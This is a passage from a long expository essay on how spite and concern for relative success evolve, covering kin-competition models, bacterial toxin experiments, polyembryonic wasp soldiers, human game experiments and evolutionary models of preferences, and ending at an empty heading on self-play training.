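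This method counts only the immediate losses. The poison that takes only 2 of the poisoner's seeds destroys 18 of the victim's. At the original odds of one in two, those seeds were worth 1 seedling to the poisoner and 9 to the victim. Relatedness in a pot of five is −¼, and multiplying it by the victim's loss of 9 gives a benefit of 2.25. The poisoner therefore seems to lose 1 seedling and gain 2.25 by harming a negative relative, which looks like spite. But the 2.25 seedlings are the poisoner's own offspring, because the poison freed ten places and the poisoner's 18 seeds, out of the 80 left, can expect to fill 2.25 of them.

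### Territories larger than an animal needs

A well-known test case in this dispute is the *super-territory*, a territory larger than its owner needs, held to keep others from breeding. Jared Verner, and then Knowlton and Parker, suggested in the late 1970s that animals might hold such territories. An animal that did so would spend effort defending land it had no use for, apparently out of spite.

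Patel and colleagues reworked Knowlton and Parker's model. A population of N animals lives in several separate groups. Each unit of land an animal tries to claim lowers its fecundity by a fraction *a*, and also leaves less room for its groupmates to breed. With fewer young around, all the remaining young in the population find it easier to win a territory in the next generation. Selection increases the size of the claim until it reaches

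1/(*aN*).

If each unit claimed takes away 5% of an animal's fecundity, animals in a population of 10 should claim 2 units each, and those in a population of 100 should claim 0.2. With these claims, each animal gives up 1/N of its fecundity, where N is the population size. That is a tenth in the smaller population and a hundredth in the larger one.

Parker and Knowlton had found the same equilibrium and called the behaviour spiteful. Patel and colleagues call it selfish, because the animal harms its groupmates, and its relatedness to them is never negative. It is always at least as similar to them as to members of other groups. While claims are still growing towards the equilibrium, an animal that claims a little more leaves more surviving offspring. At equilibrium, if all the young disperse, the loss from claiming more land exactly equals the gain.

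Taylor's cancellation appears here too. When fewer young disperse, groupmates are closer relatives, which makes harming them less worthwhile. But the landholder's own young also stay nearby, so they benefit more from the weaker competition that the harm produces. The two effects cancel, so territory size does not depend on dispersal.

### The same predictions under different names

Both sides agree about which behaviour spreads, and they get the same territory size and the same threshold for harm. They disagree only over what to call the result. Krupp, who would classify harm by its immediate effects, acknowledges in *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) that social acts are hardest to tell apart in populations where any benefit to some must harm others.

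Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, whose method Patel and colleagues adopted, argue in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* that in a population of constant size, an act that is spiteful towards some individuals is always altruistic towards others. The plant that gave up 1.25 seedlings to make its poison caused a stranger to lose 6.25 and the plant's relatives to gain 7.5. One could call this spite towards the stranger or altruism towards the relatives.

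The same harmful act can also be selfish or spiteful depending on how many young migrate. Lehmann and colleagues model groups in which young animals harm immigrants. In groups of five where the loss from harming is 15% of the damage done, their formulas imply that harming is selfish as long as fewer than about 19% of the young migrate. Between about 19% and 35%, it is spiteful, because it no longer brings a net benefit to the parent whose young inflict it, but it still spreads because it helps that parent's relatives. Above about 35%, selection acts against it.

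Patel and colleagues' classification is useful in practice because it suggests a test. If animals lost the ability to tell relatives from strangers, strict spite should disappear, but selfish harm should continue. By this standard, local competition alone does not produce real spite. It makes selfish harm more beneficial to the actor, and it makes strict spite more likely where animals can already direct harm away from their kin. Watson and colleagues note that strict spite is difficult to confirm in the wild, partly because researchers can seldom rule out that the actor benefits later.

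### Populations that can die out

Hamilton's point about failing twigs applies whatever one calls the harm. Smead and Forber (2019), in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*, tested it in simulations where the population could grow, shrink or disappear. A spiteful individual pays a cost c to deprive its partner of a benefit b. By Schaffer's rule, spite does better whenever

N < b/c + 1.

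In many of their simulations, b was 0.7. If being spiteful lowers an individual's own payoff by 0.01, spite has the advantage in any population smaller than 71. But population size also depends on how the members behave, because higher payoffs mean more births while crowding means more deaths. With a carrying capacity of 200, their formulas imply that a wholly social population settles at around 162 individuals and a wholly spiteful one at around 20. Spite can therefore help keep the population small enough to favour spite.

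Most simulations began with between 1 and 10 individuals of each type and ran for 10,000 generations. At carrying capacities of 50 or 100, populations that turned spiteful were in real danger of extinction, as Hamilton expected. At 200, spite often took over and lasted, provided it only slightly reduced the spiteful individual's own fitness. At 400, social behaviour usually prevailed. Hamilton's argument therefore seems right for the smallest populations but not for somewhat larger ones.

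A third type, which harmed only individuals of other types, did much better, taking over in at least 89% of the simulations with b at 0.7 and a cost of 0.05 or less. Its members spare one another, so they avoid the losses that endanger a wholly spiteful population. This harm is arguably closer to strict spite, since it falls on individuals who lack the actor's genes for the behaviour. However, it requires individuals to recognise each other's types perfectly. When they had to rely on signals that any type could send, populations alternated between social behaviour and selective harm.

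In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) found that costly harm can also arise when individuals' behaviour and choice of partners evolve together.

### When more valuable help favours spite

Forber and Smead (2014), in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, found that spite can become more common as cooperation becomes more rewarding. In their model, a prosocial individual gives its partner a payoff of b, while a spiteful one gives up c of its own payoff to leave its partner with only 1.

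| | Partner is prosocial | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | b | 1 |
| Spiteful | b − c | 1 − c |

Being prosocial always pays better in a given encounter. But in a population of N, selection favours spite when

b > c(N − 1) + 1.

If an individual loses 0.1 by withholding help and the population is 100, this happens once b exceeds 10.9. Withholding help deprives a partner of b − 1, so the damage grows as help becomes more valuable, while the loss to the individual who withholds it stays the same. By Patel and colleagues' standard, this would again be selfish harm in a population of fixed size, because the individual who withholds help gains surviving offspring.

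Chance also affects the results. When b is 26, a cost of 0.1 hardly changes anyone's reproductive success, so chance largely determines which type takes over. Forber and Smead repeated their simulations with formulas under which selection could never favour spite. The share of populations that spite took over still rose with b, approaching half.

Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, offers two partial solutions. One is to assume that two spiteful individuals do each other extra damage when they meet, for instance by fighting. The extra damage cannot keep out the first spiteful individual, which has no other to fight, so the threshold for its success stays at 10.9. But it does limit the spread of spite. If b is 26 and each fight does 1 point of damage, selection favours spite under Heydon's formula only until about 16 of the population of 100 are spiteful.

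The other solution is to give two prosocial individuals a bonus when they meet, as when animals catch larger prey by hunting together. This protects a prosocial population much better. With a bonus of 1 point, a lone spiteful individual has an advantage only if b is greater than 108.9. But the protection weakens as prosocial individuals become rare and seldom meet, so the bonus might not help them return once spite is common. Heydon also finds that neither solution removes the effect of chance, and that spite could still take over in roughly half of all populations when b is very large.

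## Has this been observed in organisms and people?

Bacteria offer the most direct tests of the theory, because researchers can choose which strains meet and which compete for a place in the next generation. Nearly all bacteria make *bacteriocins*, protein toxins that kill other strains of the same or closely related species. Each toxin gene sits close to a gene for immunity, so the toxin spares the producer's clones. Many producers have to burst to release the toxin, so they can't eat the food their victims leave behind and, unlike the poisonous plant, gain nothing from the harm. If their clones take most of that food, the killing is a good candidate for spite in the strict sense.

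### Toxins in mixed and separate tubes

Since spite should do best at intermediate levels of kinship, a toxin should help its producers most when they make up an intermediate share of the cells around them. It should also help them more when competition is local. Hashem and Van Impe (2022), in *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms*, simulated a strain that gave up a tenth of its growth to make a weak toxin. The strain outgrew a neighbour that made no toxin, but ended up smaller than it would have if neither had made any. The toxin therefore helps the strain only if competition is local enough.

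Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, put both predictions into one model. Let *c* be the growth a producer gives up, *k* the growth a sensitive cell loses near the toxin, *p* the producers' share of the whole population and *a* the share of competition that is local. If two cells picked at random found each colony, the producers' fitness exceeds the average by roughly

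(1 − *p*) × [*a*(*k* + *c*)/2 + (1 − *a*)*pk* − *c*].

Suppose the toxin reduces its producers' growth by 1% and its victims' by 10%. When producers are 5% of the population, they have an advantage of about 4.3% if competition is entirely local and a disadvantage of about 0.5% if it is global. When they are half the population, their advantage is about 2% in both cases. If a single cell founds each colony, producers never meet a victim, so the toxin can't benefit them.

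The experiment used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one that made a toxin called pyocin S2 and one that was sensitive to it. Each population lived in six tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. In half the populations every tube held both strains, and in the other half each tube held only one. After ten hours of growth, the researchers chose the founders of the next round in one of two ways. For global competition they pooled all the tubes and picked colonies at random, so a tube that had grown well contributed more. For local competition they plated the tubes separately, which removed any benefit from being in a productive tube. They did this five times, with six replicates of the whole experiment.

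Mixing the strains helped the toxin producers a great deal (P < 0.0001; chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 10,000 trials). Local competition helped them less, but the effect was still statistically significant (P < 0.015). When each tube held only one strain and competition was global, the sensitive strain took over every population because it grew faster and was never exposed to the toxin.

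The scale of competition tended to matter more in the single-strain tubes, where the toxin had no victims and local competition only protected the producers from the consequences of growing slowly. In the mixed tubes, producers became more common under both kinds of competition. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that producers need victims nearby to benefit from their toxin than that local competition makes killing them more beneficial. However, the researchers started the producers at 50%, where their model predicts that scale has almost no effect, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

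An earlier experiment by Griffin, West and Buckling used nearly the same design to study a helpful trait, the release of molecules that gather iron for every cell nearby. The results were the reverse, with helpers doing best among close relatives and under global competition.

In *Spite versus Cheats*, Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) tested how the benefit of producing a toxin depends on how common the producers are. They mixed producers with sensitive cells at seven starting frequencies, from 0.1% to 99.9%, and ran the same mixtures with a mutant that lacked the toxin gene. As predicted, the toxin benefited its producers most at intermediate frequencies. When the sensitive cells also cheated, by using the producers' iron-gathering molecules and making few of their own, the benefit stayed high even when producers were very common.

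*Bacteriocins, spite and virulence* (2004) had also predicted that an infection should harm its host least when kinship among the bacteria is intermediate, because the bacteria then do one another the most damage. Inglis and other colleagues had confirmed this in caterpillars in 2009. In the 2012 experiment, in which the producers' rivals were cheats, the caterpillars survived longest when producers made up 1% or 50% of the injected bacteria and died sooner when producers made up 99%.

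It is less certain that making the toxin harms the producers, as strict spite requires. In a 2011 study, the sensitive strain outgrew the producers when each grew alone, but it did not outgrow the mutant without the toxin gene, which suggests that making the toxin slows growth. In a 2012 study, however, producers and mutants grew at about the same rate when each grew alone. Biologists also don't know whether cells have to burst to release this particular pyocin.

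### Cells that are immune but don't kill

Toxin producers also face competition from cells that keep the immunity but stop making the toxin. *Toxin production spontaneously becomes regulated by local cell density in evolving bacterial populations* (Doekes, de Boer and Hermsen, 2019) reviews this competition. In a shaken flask, the immune cells benefit from the killing as much as the producers do, without the burden of making the toxin, and they replace the producers. On a plate, the food that a producer frees is mostly next to its own clones. Producers invade patches of sensitive cells, immune cells invade patches of producers, and sensitive cells, which grow fastest, invade patches of immune cells, so all three types can persist. Experiments with *Escherichia coli* in flasks, on plates and in mice agreed with this account.

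Toxin producers do not always win, even when interactions are local. Doekes and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of bacteria on a grid with randomly chosen fitness penalties and ranges. Sensitive cells that made no toxin took over in 1,737 of them, and the three types coexisted in 228.

### A rival explanation from shared food

A peak at intermediate genetic distance also has a possible explanation other than kinship. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* (Schoustra, Dench and colleagues, 2012) proposes that toxins are most useful against strains that are different enough to lack immunity but similar enough to eat the same food. Killing a very distant strain would free food that the killer can't use.

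Researchers took toxins from two laboratory strains of *P. aeruginosa* and applied them, at increasing dilutions, to 55 strains from cystic fibrosis patients. Both sets of toxins were most potent against strains at an intermediate genetic distance. The pattern was clear for one laboratory strain, where distance accounted for about 35% of the variation in potency, and weaker for the other, where it accounted for 16%. The researchers also tested which of 95 carbon sources each strain could use. More distant strains had less similar diets, as the explanation requires, but only one laboratory strain's toxins showed a statistically significant peak in potency at intermediate dietary similarity.

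The two explanations are compatible. Inglis and colleagues used the same victim throughout and varied only how many producers were in the tube, so differences in diet between victims can't have caused the peak they found. Schoustra and colleagues varied the victim instead. They measured what the toxins can kill, which doesn't show whether producers would have spread as a result.

*Spatial structure maintains diversity of pyocin inhibition in household Pseudomonas aeruginosa* found that strains sampled from different houses inhibited each other more often than strains from the same drain did. This seems to conflict with the idea that bacteria benefit most from killing local rivals, but the strains in a drain may be the survivors of earlier killing that eliminated the vulnerable ones. A study of soil bacteria found no such trend, possibly because its sampling sites were too far apart.

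### Sisters that kill their brothers

Another candidate for strict spite is *Copidosoma floridanum*, a wasp that develops inside caterpillars. The mother usually lays one female and one male egg in a caterpillar, and each egg divides into many genetically identical embryos, so broods of 600 or more can emerge. Most larvae become adult wasps, but a few become soldiers, which have large jaws, never moult, and die when their siblings finish eating the caterpillar.

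In *Intragenomic conflict over soldier allocation in polyembryonic parasitoid wasps*, Rautiala and Gardner describe two explanations for why these wasps produce soldiers. Soldiers might benefit the whole brood, for instance by killing other parasites, or they might kill siblings of the opposite sex. A female shares all her genes with her sisters but only some with her brothers. As The New York Times (2007) reported, a few males can fertilise thousands of females, so any additional males only compete with their sisters for food. The brothers, however, would leave more copies of their genes if the brood contained more males.

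Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007), in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*, worked out that most soldiers should be male if they mainly defend the brood, but female if they mainly fight over the sex ratio. In this species and its close relatives, most or all soldiers are female. They attack their brothers, which seem to hide in the caterpillar's fat, and the surviving brood can be as little as 10% male. This is good evidence for the conflict, though biologists had reported the excess of female soldiers as early as 1947, so the model explained a known fact. Its prediction that populations with less inbreeding should have more conflict would be a stronger test. Soldiers that develop later in the brood's life do more to defend it, so both explanations may be partly right.

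The model's formula also shows why the scale of competition matters. Suppose a brood has equal numbers of males and females, and all the males leave to mate elsewhere. If a sister counts as 1 to a female soldier, a brother counts as ¼ and the average nestmate as ⅝. A soldier that kills two brothers loses ½ through their deaths and 1 through her own sterility, for a total of 1½. This frees three shares of food. If her nestmates get all of this food, the gain is 3 × ⅝, or about 1.9, and selection favours soldiers. If they get only half, she has to kill more than 11 brothers to make up for her sterility, and if they get 40% or less, she can't make up for it by killing any number of brothers.

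Because a soldier is sterile, she can't gain offspring from the harm she does. Gardner and colleagues still call the label "spite" a semantic choice, because one can rearrange the same formula to describe altruism towards her sisters. The evidence on whom soldiers attack is mixed. In experiments that Gardner and colleagues cite, soldiers attacked closer relatives less, but stopped discriminating when researchers removed the membrane around the other larvae. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) report the opposite tendency in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*.

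### Prizes for beating a neighbour

In the bacterial experiments, the scale of competition could matter without the cells responding to it, because selection changed the proportions of the strains. Experiments on people last an hour or two and nobody reproduces, so they test the effect of incentives, by measuring whether people behave differently when the rules of comparison change.

One such test uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 points each if they both cooperate and 1 point each if neither does. Over many rounds, they have a good reason to cooperate, because doing so can earn them more 3s later. But if a prize goes to the higher scorer, 3–3 and 1–1 are both ties, so cooperating with each other brings neither player closer to the prize. West, Gardner and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, argue that such local competition weakens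 the usual explanations of cooperation between unrelated people, such as returning favours and punishing cheats. In their experiment, people playing for cash prizes cooperated less when competition for the prizes was more local.

Pat Barclay and Brian Stoller applied the same idea to the ultimatum game in *Local competition sparks concerns for fairness in the ultimatum game* (2014). A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 gains $2 but ends up $6 behind the proposer, while refusing leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense if a prize depends on how the responder compares with the proposer, but accepting makes sense if it depends on how the responder compares with a large group. Barclay and Stoller gave prizes on each basis, and responders demanded more when they were compared with their partner.

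We would expect both results from people who simply want the prize. The results don't rule out a wish to be ahead for its own sake, and responders in ordinary ultimatum games do turn down money even though there is no prize for beating the proposer. Barclay and Stoller suggest that local competition in the past could have shaped this dislike of unequal shares. Their experiment fits that suggestion, but people who hadn't inherited such a dislike could have behaved the same way once they understood the rules.

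### Watching rivals' profits

In Cournot experiments, researchers can change what players see without changing how they are paid. Players earn money according to their own profit, with no bonus for finishing ahead. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had groups of four run competing firms for 40 rounds, with different amounts of information about the market and about one another. Players competed less fiercely when they knew more about demand and costs, and more fiercely when they saw more of their rivals' output and profits. Some of those who saw more of their rivals copied whoever was doing best.

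In *Imitation: theory and experimental evidence* (2007), Jose Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler found that players produced more when they saw their direct rivals than when they saw firms in the same position in other markets. A firm that expands looks successful to the rivals it hurts, but it doesn't hurt firms in other markets, so they have less reason to copy it. Oesterheld's split tournament works on a similar principle.

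Such copying need not come from a wish to harm rivals, since a player who knows little about the market may reasonably take a rival's high profit as a hint about what works. The 1,200-round experiment by Friedman and colleagues supports this reading. Within the first 50 rounds, players had driven the price close to the cost of production, as expected if they were imitating each other. After about 100 rounds they abandoned imitation and began to cut output, and most pairs ended up close to the level that maximized their combined profit. A strong wish to stay ahead would have made such low output hard to sustain, because the less both players produce, the bigger the lead one of them can take by producing a little more.

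## Does selection for relative success build a desire for it?

People who want to be ahead of others may have inherited that desire. But selection acts on desires only indirectly, through how people's behavior affects the number of descendants they leave, and people with quite different desires can behave the same way.

Economists study this question with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the results. In most evolutionary models, individuals inherit a behaviour, such as playing hawk, but in this approach they inherit a preference, in the form of a utility function, and choose the behaviour that best satisfies it. That behaviour earns them a payoff, which determines how common the preference is in the next generation. For example, an inherited wish to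 see a neighbour suffer spreads only if acting on it brings in more food, money or children than acting on other preferences does.

### When plain self-interest survives

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, illustrates the approach with two people who fish in the same lake. If one fishes for x hours and the other for y hours, the first gets a payoff of

(10 − y/2)x − x².

Each hour brings in less when the other person fishes more, and long days are tiring. If both people want only the highest payoff for themselves, they each fish for 4 hours and get a payoff of 16.

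Now suppose a rare mutant wants to maximize her own payoff minus half of her partner's. She meets self-interested partners who can't tell that she is different, so they fish for 4 hours as usual. Her best choice is then to fish for 4.5 hours, which lowers her payoff from 16 to 15.75 and her partner's from 16 to 15. She gets more than her partner, but in a huge population nearly everyone else still gets 16, so her preference dies out.

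The same reasoning works for other games and other preferences. Self-interested people make the best choice against one another. A rare mutant meets almost only self-interested people, so it gets less if it does anything different. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo proved one version of this result in 2001, and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved another in 2007. The result requires a large population, random pairing and private preferences. If any one of these conditions is missing, self-interest can lose to other preferences.

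In a small population, the partner's loss matters. If everyone else kept to 4 hours, the spiteful fisher would have an advantage under the 1/(N − 1) rule in any population of fewer than five.

### Spite that a rival can see

Alger next lets the partners see each other's preferences. The self-interested partner now knows that the spiteful fisher will work long hours, which makes his own hours less productive, so he cuts back to about 3.87 hours. She fishes for about 4.52. He gets 14.98 and she gets 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that each person gets when both are self-interested. Her preference can therefore spread even in an infinite population.

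She gains because he fishes less, so his lower payoff is only a side effect. Her spite works as a commitment because it makes her want to fish for 4.5 hours even after he cuts back. A self-interested fisher who announced a 4.5-hour day would have no reason to follow through once the partner had cut back.

As spite spreads, spiteful people start to meet each other, and two people with her preference get only 14.8 each. Selection therefore favours a milder form. If k is the effect of one person's effort on the return to the other's, which is −½ on this lake, the stable weight on the other person's payoff is

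k / (2 − k),

or −0.2 here. Once everyone has this weight, they all fish for about 4.17 hours and get 15.63, less than they got when everyone was self-interested. Yet self-interest can't return, because a self-interested newcomer would get only 15.58.

The formula gives a positive weight when one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as when people hunt large animals together. If k is ½, the stable weight is +⅓. A visibly altruistic hunter works harder, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too. Helmut Bester and Güth, who developed this model in 1998, allowed only for altruism and self-interest. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov added negative weights two years later and found that spite could be stable as well. Making preferences visible therefore favours whichever attitude makes a partner respond usefully, whether altruistic or spiteful.

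Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, study players who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average. In broad classes of games, including models of arms races and of public goods, these players get higher absolute payoffs than rivals who care only about absolute payoff.

The two-firm market in which the price is 12 minus total output is an extreme case. As before, a firm that cares only about its lead makes 6 units whatever its rival does. A profit-maximising rival that knows this will cut its output from 4 units to 3, which makes the price 3. The firm that cares only about its lead then earns 18, more than the 16 it would earn if both firms maximised profit, and its rival earns 9. An owner could exploit this by paying a manager for the firm's lead rather than its profit, as long as the rival knows about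 the contract. If both owners did this, both firms would earn nothing.

Wanting to be ahead can also leave a player worse off. In one example from Koçkesen and colleagues, two players could settle on choices that give the envious player 3 and her rival 2. But she would rather switch to a move that gives her 2 and her rival nothing, so those choices aren't stable. The only stable outcome left gives her 2 and her rival 3.

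Selection can also leave a population with a mix of types. Alger and Weibull describe a hawk–dove game in which a hawk gets 4 against a dove, who gets nothing, while two doves get 2 each and two hawks lose 1 each. If everyone is self-interested, the average payoff is ⅔. If some people always play hawk and others can recognize them, self-interested people play dove against them. The committed hawks then multiply until there are ten for every three self-interested people, and both types average about 0.15.

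### Ways around a commitment

A visible commitment works only on people who respond to it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, adds people who take a fixed action whatever their partner is like, such as always fishing for 4 hours on the lake. Spite is then one of several possible outcomes. A population that always fishes for 4 hours can persist, since no newcomer does better against its members than they do against each other. A population with the stable degree of spite can persist too, but it can't keep out people who fish for 4.17 hours out of habit, because they get the same payoffs as the spiteful people.

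Visible preferences could also help people to cooperate. Suppose some mutants fish for only 3.33 hours when they recognise one another, but otherwise behave like everyone else. They get 16.67 from each other and lose nothing elsewhere, so they can invade the mildly spiteful population. Economists call this a *secret handshake*. Dekel and colleagues showed that, in a game with finitely many actions, if any preference is possible and everyone's preferences are visible, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, where no other shared way of playing would give everyone more. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a handshake takes more brainpower than a simple rule, and that this could stop it from spreading.

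The prediction of spite therefore depends heavily on what the modeller lets people inherit, and also on how well people can recognise each other's preferences. Partners who meet repeatedly can learn these preferences, but they have a reason to fake their own, since someone who seems spiteful on the lake gets the benefit without working the long hours.

### Preferences on islands

Human ancestors probably lived in groups of 5 to 150 adults, with limited movement between groups. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, ask which preferences evolve under these conditions when individuals can't see each other's preferences and so can't use spite as a commitment.

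They use the *island model*, a standard tool in biology much like Taylor's patches. There are infinitely many islands, each with *n* adults who play a game. Their payoffs affect how likely they are to survive and how many children they have. Each child leaves for a random island with probability *m*, and the children on each island compete for the places of adults who have died.

Because some children stay at home, neighbours may have inherited the same preference from a recent ancestor. The relatedness *r* is the chance that a given neighbour did. A person's children also compete with neighbours' children for places, and the *coefficient of fitness interdependence*, λ, measures how strongly. It is the fitness a person loses if every neighbour's payoff rises by one unit, divided by the fitness the person gains if their own payoff rises by one unit. λ is negative if higher payoffs for neighbours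 raise the person's fitness instead.

When the game has only a small effect on fitness, Alger and colleagues can write down a utility function that no other can displace. With two adults on each island, it is the sum of three parts:

- (1 − λ)(1 − *r*) × own payoff
- (1 − λ)*r* × the payoff one would get if the neighbour acted in the same way
- λ(1 − *r*) × (own payoff − neighbour's payoff)

The first part is ordinary self-interest. Alger and colleagues call the second part Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. This part evolves because a neighbour who has inherited the same preference really will act the same way. The third part is a concern for relative payoff, which is spiteful when λ is positive and altruistic when λ is negative.

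If all the adults die after reproducing and half the children leave, relatedness and interdependence are both 1/7, and the self-interested, Kantian and comparative parts have weights in the ratio 6:1:1. When the two islanders share Alger's lake, the Kantian part makes them fish less, because they consider how little they would catch if both fished for long hours. The comparative part makes them fish more, because a long day hurts the neighbour. The two effects cancel, and everyone fishes for 4 hours, just as self-interested people would. Taylor found that local competition cancels the effect of relatedness, and here the same cancellation happens within a person's motives. If some adults survive to the next generation, relatedness rises but interdependence does not, and the islanders become more cooperative than self-interested people.

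### War and imitation

Spite gives way to altruism in this model when groups fight. In the version with war, adults live for only one generation, and some islands fight in pairs before their members reproduce. Everyone on the losing side dies childless, and the winners take the losers' resources and have twice as many children. An island whose members have a high total payoff is more likely to win, so a neighbour's success is now useful as well as threatening.

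The formulas give these results for islands with two adults when half the children leave:

| Chance that an island goes to war | λ | Attitude to neighbour's payoff | Own payoff a person would give up to raise the neighbour's by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14 | spiteful | 0 |
| 10% | 0.08 | spiteful | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0 | indifferent | 0.14 |
| 50% | −0.11 | altruistic | 0.25 |

The last column combines all three parts of the utility function. At a 10% risk of war, the islanders' preferences are still partly spiteful, but the Kantian part outweighs the spite, so they are slightly generous overall. An observer who saw them help each other would not guess that they also dislike each other's success.

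In general, the attitude changes from spite to altruism when the risk of war reaches

2(1 − *m*)² / *n*.

With ten adults on each island and half the children leaving, a risk of 5% per generation is enough. The threshold is lower in bigger groups because each person has more neighbours whose payoffs add to the island's strength. These numbers depend on strength being proportional to total payoff. If a group is only as strong as its poorest member, for example, people should care most about whoever has least.

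Cultural transmission can have the opposite effect. Suppose children can take their preferences from any adult and tend to copy successful ones. If half of them consider only adults on their own island, and none is loyal to its parent, λ rises from 1/7 to ⅓ while relatedness stays at 1/7. The children who consider only their own island choose from a fixed set of adults, so a person can get more of them to copy him by making a neighbour less successful. On balance, people would then give up 0.2 units of payoff to lower a neighbour's by 1, and they would fish for 4.17 hours. The effect nearly vanishes in large groups. With 100 adults on each island, people would give up only about 0.003 units.

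### Different desires, the same behaviour

The population with visible preferences also ended up fishing for 4.17 hours, so someone who saw only the fishing could not tell the two populations apart. They fish that long for different reasons. People in that population had a single spiteful weight that influenced their partners. In this one, nobody can see anyone else's preferences, and people have a mixture of three motives.

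Selection can't always distinguish between such motives either. For private preferences in the island model, Alger and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that whether a utility function resists invasion depends only on the behaviours that a population with that utility function could settle into. It resists invasion exactly when each of those behaviours would itself resist invasion if people inherited behaviour directly.

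On the peaceful island with two adults, fishing for 4 hours is the behaviour that resists invasion. Self-interested people do this, as do people with the three-part preference and people who simply like fishing for exactly 4 hours. None of these types can drive out the others, and a population's history or chance may determine which it has. The proposition still rules out many desires. People who subtract half the neighbour's payoff from their own would fish for 4.44 hours, and a less spiteful type would replace them.

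How much selection can rule out depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is best for people who care only about their own payoff, and also for people who want to be ahead as well, so selection has no reason to favour either preference. The problem is especially clear in a zero-sum game, or in any two-player game with a fixed total payoff. Suppose the payoffs always add up to 10. A spiteful player who subtracts half the rival's payoff then has a utility of

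own payoff − ½ × (10 − own payoff) = 1.5 × own payoff − 5.

In a pure contest, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a spiteful player's lead over the opponent is largest when the player's own payoff is highest. The spiteful player and the self-interested player therefore want the same outcome. Alger and Weibull make the same point about people with a partly Kantian preference. So we can't tell from a pure contest whether a person or an AI agent in training is seeking the prize or the higher rank.

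But Proposition 1 applies to one game at a time, and people face many. If the lake becomes richer, so that 20 replaces 10 in the payoff formula, self-interested islanders and those with the three-part preference switch to 8 hours. Those who like fishing for exactly 4 hours keep fishing for 4 hours and get a lower payoff.

The other two types differ in a stag hunt, where mutants can invade a self-interested population but not one with the three-part preference. Suppose each of two islanders can hunt hares for a sure payoff of 1 or join a stag hunt, which gives each of them 10 if both take part and nothing to anyone who goes alone. Self-interested islanders can get stuck hunting hares, because nobody gains by switching alone. A few mutants who hunted stags would spread among them, because one in seven of the mutants' neighbours would be a fellow mutant. The formula implies that people with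 the three-part preference would switch to stags as soon as a shared stag was worth more than 8 to each of them, since they give some weight to what would happen if both switched.

The weights in the three-part preference depend on how people migrate, compete and fight, but not on which game they play. The preference should therefore continue to resist invasion when the games change, provided that the games have small effects on fitness and people understand the new payoffs. So fewer desires survive when situations are more varied, but two desires remain equally fit if they would lead to different behaviour only in situations that never arise.

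### Why have a desire rather than a habit?

If a habit of fishing for 4 hours does as well as a preference, it isn't obvious why evolution should produce preferences. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how much thinking each requires. Working out the best response to each partner takes more brainpower than following a fixed habit, so in a single game even a tiny disadvantage from the extra reasoning favours the habit. With many games, people need either a separate habit for each or one preference that applies to all of them, and the preference may be less demanding.

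To test this, they simulated populations whose members played two versions of the lake game and could see each other's preferences. In one version, the players' efforts strongly interfered with each other, and in the other they slightly helped each other. When the first version made up about a tenth or more of the games, players became spiteful in both, even though mild altruism would have been more useful in the second. A general desire can carry over from the competition that produced it to situations where it doesn't help.

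It is less clear how often costs would follow this pattern. In the simulations, preferences reliably won only when each extra habit cost at least 100 times as much as the ability to reason. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that people bear a cost for learning and recognising each new situation, whereas the ability to reason is more like a one-off cost. The simulated populations also had only ten members.

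### Other people's success as information

People might also care about relative success because it helps them judge their own choices, which has little to do with rivalry. A forager who comes home with ten fruits doesn't know from the count alone whether she did well. If her neighbours found twenty each, she probably searched in the wrong place. If they found five, the season is poor and she did well. Satisfaction that depended on this comparison would be a better guide to where to search tomorrow than satisfaction that depended only on the number of fruits, which would rise and fall with the season.

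The economist Larry Samuelson developed this idea in 2004, arguing that natural selection may have made people's satisfaction depend on what others consume to compensate for their incomplete knowledge of their surroundings. In 2007 Luis Rayo and Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion by treating happiness as a measuring instrument. An instrument with a limited range is most useful when its scale is centred on the likely results. Happiness should therefore measure success against a benchmark that moves with a person's own past results and with those of their peers. Alger and Weibull mention this work as an exception to the rule that self-interest prevails when nobody's choices affect anyone else.

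In these accounts, a concern for relative success can evolve even where selection rewards only absolute success. The fact that people care about their standing therefore does not by itself show that their ancestors gained by outcompeting their neighbours. The concern would also give people little reason to harm their neighbours, because destroying a neighbour's fruit would bring the forager no food and would make the comparison useless as a guide.

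The two explanations imply different patterns of envy. If relative concerns evolved because other people's success is informative, people should mind a neighbour's good harvest more than a neighbour's lottery win, which gives no clue about where to look for food. If they evolved through competition for local places, people should mind both, because either would help the neighbour's children. The people whose results are most informative are often also the closest competitors, so it is hard to tell from everyday envy how envy evolved.

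## What do self-play and league training reward?

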